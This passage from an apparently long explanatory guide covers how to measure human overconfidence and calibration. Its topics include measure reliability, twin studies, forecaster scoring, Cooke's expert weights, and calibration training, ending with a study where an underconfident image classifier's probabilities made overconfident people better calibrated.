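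Older results fit the idea that people's overconfidence correlates more strongly between similar tasks. In 1999, Klayman's group found correlations of around 0.5 between tests of knowledge. West and Stanovich found correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between a knowledge test and a task that involved sliding pennies into a target zone.

Mixing easy and hard quizzes can also hide a person's consistency. In Moore and Healy's experiment with 18 quizzes, a common index of reliability was 0.95 for overprecision but only 0.21 for overestimation and 0.29 for overplacement. Over 18 quizzes, an index of 0.21 implies an average correlation between two quizzes of about 0.01. But someone who consistently stays close to her prior expectations will overestimate her score on hard quizzes and underestimate it on easy ones, so she will look erratic when the two are mixed.

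Finally, using one response format throughout raises the correlations. The researchers who tested the baseball fans had also joined Binnendyk and Pennycook in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people on opposite sides of a dispute. They found fairly high correlations between people's confidence in their individual answers on different tasks. The sceptics now see the project's use of the same kind of rating on every task as a weakness, because people's habits in using the scale would carry over from one task to the next.

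The evidence from both sides supports the view that some people are disposed to express more confidence than others, and this difference is clearest when a researcher averages many ratings. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that a manager could use one short test to identify who will be overconfident in a different job.

### What twins add

Comparing twins is another way to look for lasting differences. In 2020 and 2021, Australian twins (401 identical pairs and 159 fraternal pairs) attempted ten visual puzzles, then estimated their score and their rank among the participants. The correlation in overplacement was 0.31 between identical twins and 0.11 between fraternal twins. For overestimation, the correlations were 0.11 and −0.02.

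Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, the share of variation due to genes should be about twice the difference between the identical and fraternal twins' correlations. For overestimation, that rule gives 26%, which is impossible because the genetic share can't exceed the identical twins' correlation of 11%. The rule is too crude with so few fraternal pairs, so the researchers instead used a statistical model to estimate that genes account for 10% to 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% to 29% in overplacement. Earlier estimates were similar, at 16% to 34% for overplacement in Swedish adults and 18% to 28% for overestimation in Texan children.

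The higher figure for overplacement, 29%, is based on the unadjusted difference between estimated and actual rank. It fell to 17% when the researchers adjusted for the twins' actual rank, so some of what looked like inherited overconfidence was probably inherited skill at puzzles.

The model assigned most of the remaining variation to experiences that twins do not share, but this category also includes chance error in a single ten-puzzle test. If only half the variation in overestimation were stable from one day to the next, a genetic share of 19% would be 38% of the stable part. The twin results therefore suggest that some lasting differences exist, but measuring their size would require a second test. The model also implied that genes that increase overplacement reduce overestimation, but the researchers warned against reading much into this because the estimate was imprecise.

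### Comparing how well people discriminate

A tester might prefer to compare people's discrimination, since someone who is more confident when right than when wrong is useful even if her confidence is too high overall. The same two difficulties apply. One simple measure of discrimination is the gap between a person's mean confidence when right and when wrong, which was 8.6 points for Ruth's 200 answers. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* reports that this gap and four other traditional measures all rose sharply in three large data sets when the task became easier. On a visual task, a person with sharper eyesight would therefore tend to score higher even if she were no better at judging her own accuracy.

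Researchers correct for this by calculating how well confidence should separate right from wrong answers for someone with that level of performance. They then either subtract this expected value from the observed one or divide the observed value by it. Subtraction overcorrected, making people seem worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on easy tasks, while division generally overcorrected by less.

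However, the corrected measures are poor at ranking people. Seventy people did the same task on six days. The day-to-day reliability of the simple gap was 0.53 with 100 answers a day and 0.75 with 400. For the most widely used ratio measure, it was only 0.23 and 0.42, and none of the corrected measures reached 0.5 even with 400 answers. Performance on the task was also fairly stable from day to day, so the uncorrected measures are probably stable partly because they reflect ability. Average confidence was the most stable, with a reliability above 0.86 for any number of answers.

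Studies of individual differences need more participants when the measure is less reliable. Suppose people's true discrimination has a correlation of 0.3 with some perfectly measured feature of the brain. A researcher with a perfect measure of discrimination would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If the measure's reliability is 0.42, the expected correlation shrinks to 0.19 and the researcher needs about 205 people.

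### Comparing two people in practice

Even a long test measures differences between people only roughly. After 200 answers, Ruth's over/underconfidence score has a standard error of 0.032. If Tom's is the same and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.045, so the scores must differ by about 0.09 before a tester can be reasonably sure who is more overconfident. Giving them the same questions is fairer and usually narrows this margin, because a misleading question then tends to shift both scores in the same direction.

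The most extreme scorer in a group will probably get a less extreme score on the next test. Suppose a group has a mean score of +0.08, Ruth scores +0.28, and the reliability is 0.58. The best guess for her score on an equivalent test is 0.08 + 0.58 × 0.20, or about +0.20.

The tester should report confidence and accuracy separately as well as the difference, because two people can both score +0.10 when one is 95% confident and 85% correct and the other is 65% confident and 55% correct. Relating overconfidence to ability requires a second test with different questions. Measuring how overconfident someone is in general requires several unrelated topics, at least two response formats and a session on another day. For a particular job, it makes more sense to test people on the judgements they will make in that job, since the correlations between unlike tasks are so low.

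## Testing forecasters, experts and the effects of training

Testing people on the judgements they make at work often means scoring forecasts. Forecasts raise difficulties that quiz questions don't, because the tester can't control when the outcomes become known or how those outcomes are related to each other.

### One shock, fifty misses

Suppose that in January 2020 fifty economists each give a 90% interval for British economic growth that year, and that every interval lies between −1% and 3%. The pandemic arrives, the economy shrinks by about a tenth, and all fifty miss. Their misses are not independent, because all fifty were forecasting the same outcome. If they were independent, the chance that fifty calibrated economists would all miss would be one in 10⁵⁰. But a calibrated panel's intervals could all contain the outcome in nine years out of ten and all miss it in the tenth, so a study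 of a single year might find a hit rate of 100% or zero.

Asking an economist about twenty countries instead of one improves a test of her calibration less than it seems to, because a worldwide shock affects all twenty forecasts. Suppose she is calibrated, and half of the variance in her errors comes from worldwide shocks and half from causes specific to each country. About 98% of her 90% intervals will contain the true value in a year with no worldwide shock, but only about 63% will in a year with a worldwide shock of two standard deviations. Shocks at least that large occur about one year in twenty. To find out whether she is overconfident, the tester needs forecasts from more years, and should report the number of separate periods as well as the number of forecasts.

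### Updates, choices and open questions

In many forecasting competitions, people can change their forecasts until a question closes. Suppose Ruth says in March that two countries have an 80% chance of signing a treaty by the end of June, and leaves her forecast unchanged for 100 days. A tester who counts each day separately has 100 forecasts at 80%, all of which depend on the same outcome. He should average over the days so that each question counts once. He should also compare people over the same days, because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, and someone who joins in the last week will look better than someone who has been forecasting since March.

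In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin set out another test that uses updates. If Ruth is coherent, her probability today equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold tomorrow. So if she starts at *p*, the squares of all her later changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. Suppose she starts at 50%, moves to 70%, 40% and 80%, and then the countries sign. Her squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.33, compared with an expected 0.25. One question isn't enough to judge her, but if her total is too high on average over many questions, she reacts too strongly to news.

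Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing what to answer. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed four years of a tournament run for American intelligence agencies, in which people chose among the 100 to 150 questions posed each year. The researchers compared each person's score on a question with the average score on that question, so people couldn't gain by choosing questions that everyone found easy, but they could still gain by choosing topics they knew unusually well. Choosing familiar topics is sensible when forecasting, but it makes the scores a poor comparison of how well people judge their own knowledge. To compare that, the tester should assign the questions.

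Questions that have not yet resolved can badly bias the results. Suppose Ruth gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2027, 15 have happened and the other 85 are still possible. If the tester scores only the resolved questions, events she rated at 30% appear to happen every time, even though 15 events by that date fits her forecasts well. The tester should leave all 100 out until the deadline passes. Other questions never resolve, because their wording proves ambiguous or they depended on a condition that was not met. The tester should set the rule for dropping these in advance and report how many were dropped.

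### Weather, bridge, share prices and world politics

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed results from routine forecasting and experiments in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

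Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974) describes an experiment in which four Denver forecasters, with an average of 26 years' experience, predicted high and low temperatures over several months. Two of them gave intervals by making a series of even bets. Each first named a temperature that the true value was equally likely to fall above or below, then split the range on each side into two equally likely parts, and then split the outer parts again in the same way. This produced a 50% interval and a 75% interval for each of 132 temperatures. The 50% intervals contained the true temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% intervals 73.5% of the time. Both results are within about one standard error of perfect calibration.

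The four forecasters' middle estimates were wrong by 3.8°F on average, whereas the typical temperature for the month would have been wrong by 8.9°F, so the forecasters did not achieve their results by quoting long-run averages.

The other two forecasters gave probabilities for ranges of a fixed width, 5°F and 9°F, centred on their middle estimates. Their probabilities were considerably higher than the hit rates. This is the reverse of the laboratory finding that people judge a given range better than they produce one. The difference may have more to do with the forecasters than the method, because one of the two gave middle estimates that were 1.5°F too low on average. With only two people using each method, there is no way to tell.

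Bridge players first bid for a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of tricks, and then play the hand. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked players in a tournament, between the bidding and the play, for the probability that each contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

Finance executives did much worse. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market's return over the coming year, collected in regular surveys over a decade. The executives gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. These 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The executives reduced their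 low figure when the market was volatile, but not by enough, and their intervals were least accurate in those periods. Those who were too sure about the market also tended to be too sure about their own companies.

The 13,300 forecasts all concerned one market over about ten separate years. In the extreme case where all the executives gave the same interval each year, the study would amount to ten hits or misses. Even then, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the low hit rate, because a calibrated group with 80% intervals would have four or fewer hits in ten years only about 0.6% of the time. But the 36% figure is much less certain than it would be with 13,300 independent forecasts, and it could have been considerably higher in a calmer decade.

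The tournament that Chang and colleagues studied gave better results. In 2017, Don Moore and colleagues analysed three years of its data, covering thousands of forecasters and hundreds of events. Average confidence was only about 3 percentage points higher than accuracy, with most of the excess in the most confident forecasts. As information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Among trained forecasters who worked in teams, the excess was about 1 point.

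These differences are small enough for the choice of questions to matter. If over/underconfidence scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, 300 questions would give a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, however many people answered them. The study is therefore strong evidence against overconfidence of 10 or 15 points, but weaker evidence that forecasters were overconfident at all.

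### Why some groups are well calibrated

Weather forecasters and expert bridge players judge similar cases over and over, and find out within hours or days whether they were right. A forecaster who sees that it rains on only half of the days when she says 70% can start saying 50% on such days. The Denver forecasters had been issuing probabilities of rain for nearly six years on average before the experiment began. A finance executive who predicts the market a year ahead gets one result a year, and may have forgotten what she expected by the time it arrives. The theorems that Kadane and Lichtenstein review also depend on prompt feedback.

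Weather forecasters also have good records of how often each kind of weather occurs. But someone forecasting whether a particular government will fall must first decide which past cases are similar.

Experience and feedback don't always improve forecasting. In the intelligence tournament, forecasters could see their own scores and rankings, but Chang and colleagues found that having taken part in earlier years did not significantly improve their performance. In the third year, untrained newcomers even had slightly better average scores than untrained veterans. The questions covered many unrelated subjects and took weeks or months to resolve, so forecasters may have found it hard to tell what to learn from a bad score.

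Selection could also explain part of the difference Keren found, because people who judge their chances badly may give up bridge or never become experts. To find out whether practice itself produces good calibration, a researcher would have to follow the same players as they gained experience, including those who stopped playing.

### Cooke's score for expert panels

Organisations that need to estimate something nobody will know for years, such as how fast a dam will erode, often ask a panel of experts. They then have to decide how much to trust each one. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed that the experts first answer "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers the tester already knows or will know soon.

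For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If *p* stands for these expected shares and *s* for the shares the tester observes, the distance between them is:

*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

A range that contains no true values adds nothing to the sum. With *N* seed questions, the expert's calibration score is:

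Calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2*NI*

The calibration score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would be at least as far from the expected shares as this expert was. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's intervals are, and the expert's weight in the panel's combined answer is proportional to the result. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight.

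With ten seed questions, one or two true values can change the score a great deal:

| True values in each range, lowest to highest | Hits within the 90% interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 7 | 0.31 |
| 0, 3, 4, 3 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2 | 5 | 0.01 |

If their intervals are equally narrow, an expert with eight hits out of ten gets about eight times the weight of one with six. But an expert whose true hit rate is only 70% will get eight or more hits 38% of the time. The two rows with seven hits show that the score also falls when the misses are all on one side. This is reasonable because the expert may be biased, but three values above the intervals could also come from one shock that affected several seed questions.

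The score also depends on the number of questions. An expert whose four ranges contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of the true values scores 0.83 with ten seed questions, 0.22 with 50 and 0.0005 with 200, although her intervals are equally good in all three cases. The score measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, and a longer test provides more evidence. A tester should therefore use the score only to compare experts who answered the same questions, and should report hit rates alongside it.

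Robert Clemen questioned in 2008 whether Cooke's weights do better than equal weights on questions not used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke responded in 2017 by using some of the seed questions from past panels to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights usually did better than equal weights. This is fairly good evidence that the weights carry some information, even when they come from a few questions. It doesn't show that the seed questions resemble the ones the organisation wants answered, which may concern rarer events or a more distant future.

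### Better judgement or lower confidence?

Training can improve the calibration of an overconfident panel or workforce without improving its members' judgement.

Suppose Ruth learns in a course that most people are overconfident, and from then on halves the distance between her confidence and 50%. Where she would have said 70%, 90% or 100%, she now says 60%, 70% or 75%. She then answers 200 new questions exactly as accurately as before.

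| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 78% | 64% |
| Proportion correct | 70% | 70% |
| Over/underconfidence score | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Calibration index | 0.0125 | 0.0040 |
| Resolution | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| Brier score | 0.2120 | 0.2035 |

Suppose that after training, a forecaster marks 70% on answers she used to mark 90%. Her calibration index falls by two-thirds and her Brier score improves, but her resolution stays the same because she is no better at telling which of her answers are right. The change still helps anyone who relies on her probabilities, as long as the questions stay equally hard. On an easy subject, where 95% of the answers she used to mark 90% were correct, she is now badly underconfident.

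To tell whether people have become better at judging what they know or only more cautious, the tester should report resolution along with calibration, and use easy questions as well as hard ones. Someone who has only become more cautious will be better calibrated on the hard questions and worse calibrated on the easy ones. Resolution can also rise because people have learned more about the subject, so the tester should check whether the proportion of correct answers rose too.

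A control group is necessary because scores change for many reasons besides training. In the intelligence tournament, the average Brier score of people who received no training improved by 19%, from 0.42 in the first year to 0.34 in the third, as the questions and participants changed. (These scores use Brier's original formula, which gives values twice as large as the version used for Ruth.) A tester who followed only the trained forecasters would have seen their score fall from 0.38 to 0.32 and might have credited the course.

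The test after training needs new questions, because people who received feedback may remember the answers. Some questions should be on subjects that the training did not cover, to find out whether what people learned applies beyond the subjects they practised on.

Employers who train only their most overconfident staff will see scores improve on a retest even if the training does nothing, because of regression to the mean. Suppose a group's over/underconfidence scores average +0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the test has a reliability of 0.58. The most overconfident fifth will average about +0.22. On an equivalent test, with no training, they will average about +0.16. To measure a course's effect, the tester should pick the worst scorers first and then randomly assign half of them to take it. Regression will improve both halves' averages by about 0.06, so any difference between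 them is due to the course.

Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced, since even a coherent person can be miscalibrated if they get no feedback. An employer who has to act on that person's probabilities may still find the training worthwhile.

### Training with personal feedback

The best-known early attempt to train calibration is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980). In two experiments, 24 people answered sets of 200 general-knowledge questions and received personal feedback on their calibration after each set. Some did 11 sessions and others three. Calibration improved appreciably, but all the improvement came between the first session and the second. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others, one of which asked for percentiles of unknown quantities. About a third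 of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before the training started.

Such quick learning suggests that people adjusted their general level of confidence, which one round of feedback can teach. A second study supports this interpretation. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 500 two-choice questions to 15 of the people they had trained, 12 untrained people and eight experts. The experts were psychologists who studied calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, and their research assistants.

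Most of the questions asked which of two places had more people or was farther away, and the rest asked which of two events came first. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided each pair's larger number by its smaller one and classed the half of the questions with the largest ratios as easy, so they could identify the hard questions without using anyone's answers. People got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

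They then measured how far each person's confidence followed the difficulty:

Sensitivity = (mean confidence on easy questions − mean confidence on hard ones) / (proportion correct on easy questions − proportion correct on hard ones)

A sensitivity of 1 means that confidence changes as much as accuracy does, and zero means that it doesn't change at all.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
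| Proportion correct | 0.684 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Over/underconfidence score | +0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Calibration index | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group scored best on the calibration index, and the experts scored hardly better than people who had never heard of calibration. All eight experts were underconfident. They knew that people are usually overconfident and seem to have corrected for it too much. Five of them answered 19% of the easy questions with 50% confidence, as though guessing, but got 65% of those right.

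The trained group's good index may be partly due to luck. Its sensitivity was no better than the untrained group's, so its members were less confident on easy and hard questions alike. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that trained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 63% right. Both their training and this test were close to that difficulty. For untrained people the figure was 78%, so they might have looked like the better judges on a test that easy.

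The trained people and the experts were clearly more careful about claiming certainty than the untrained people. Untrained people gave a probability of 100% to 22% of their answers and were wrong on 15% of those. Trained people did so for about 10% of their answers and were wrong on 4% of those, and the experts' figures were 8% and 3%.

The experts were the only group whose confidence followed difficulty reasonably well, but they may not have learned this from research on calibration. They also knew more of the answers, and nobody had tested them before they entered the field. Nineteen Oregon Research Institute employees with similar backgrounds had been severely overconfident in an earlier test, before they knew anything about calibration. This suggests that the experts were cautious because they knew the research, but it provides little evidence about their sensitivity to difficulty.

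### Training in the forecasting tournament

The tournament provides much stronger evidence about training because Chang and colleagues assigned people to training at random. The training, which the researchers revised every year, took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, update on new evidence and watch for common biases.

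| Year | Untrained: people | Untrained: Brier score | Trained: people | Trained: Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

In the first year, another 113 people took a different course, on thinking through scenarios, and improved by 11%. This makes it harder to attribute the benefits of training to any particular lesson. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick which principles they had used. Their forecasts were most accurate when they ticked comparison with similar past events, but they may have ticked it more often on questions where useful past cases were easy to find.

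Less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by an impressive 6% to 12%, but the scores do not show how much of the gain came from better-judged confidence. The tournament scored people's forecasts every day, so anyone who updated promptly did better. Trained people made more forecasts per question in every year, and in the first year this accounted for about a sixth of the effect. In the third year, the course also advised people to choose questions on which they had an advantage. Comparing scores with each question's average does not remove that benefit. Moore's finding that training reduced overconfidence suggests that calibration improved as well.

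The researchers also left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer in a year. If the training made weaker forecasters more likely to drop out, or to stay, the remaining groups were not strictly comparable. The groups were similar in size and in how many forecasts each person made, so this selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

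In 2024, Megan Kelly and David Mandel reported a test of a commercial calibration course taken by 70 intelligence analysts. The analysts gave interval estimates and answered two-choice questions before and after the course. Their intervals were too narrow beforehand and much better afterwards. On the two-choice questions, however, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

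Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident without making them better at monitoring what they knew. If the test had used only intervals, the course would have looked successful. Practice might explain part of a change between a first and second test, but it would not readily explain why confidence fell even where it was already too low.

### Learning caution from a cautious AI

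*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a study released in November 2026, used a stronger design and reached a similar conclusion. In its experiment, 300 people with no medical training looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each one. After judging each of the next 100, they saw the prediction of an image-recognition model that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new images with no help or feedback.

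The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups of 100, who saw the same model's predictions in different forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given how often the model was right. The second saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore usually close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

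Only the first group's calibration improved. Its average calibration index fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' indices hardly changed. The final test was slightly longer than the first, which alone would lower the index by at most about 0.002. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, and the first group's resolution did not improve reliably more than the others'.

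To find out what the first group had learned, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers:

log-odds of a blast = *α* × log-odds of the stated probability + *β*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A calibrated person has an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0, and an *α* below 1 means that the person's probabilities are too extreme. The first group's average *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so its members' probabilities became less extreme on average but were still too extreme. If *β* is zero, an answer of 90% corresponds to a true chance of about 65% when *α* is 0.29 and 77% when *α* is 0.55.

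The researchers then used the fitted curves to correct the answers people gave before and after seeing the model's predictions. If a person has only moved all her answers towards 50% by the same rule, the correction undoes the change and her corrected answers will be as informative as before. If she has learned which cells are hard to classify, her corrected answers will spread further towards 0% and 100%. The spread grew very slightly in all three groups, and no more in the groups that had seen probabilities than in the group that had seen only categories. This comparison was exploratory and relied on inspecting a graph, but, like the results for resolution, it indicates that the first group learned to be more cautious in general without learning which cells called for the most caution.

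The cautious display worked because these people were overconfident. At the start, nearly half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. The same display would probably make an underconfident person worse. All the testing took place in one session of about an hour, so it is unknown whether the caution would last until the next day or carry over to a different kind of image.
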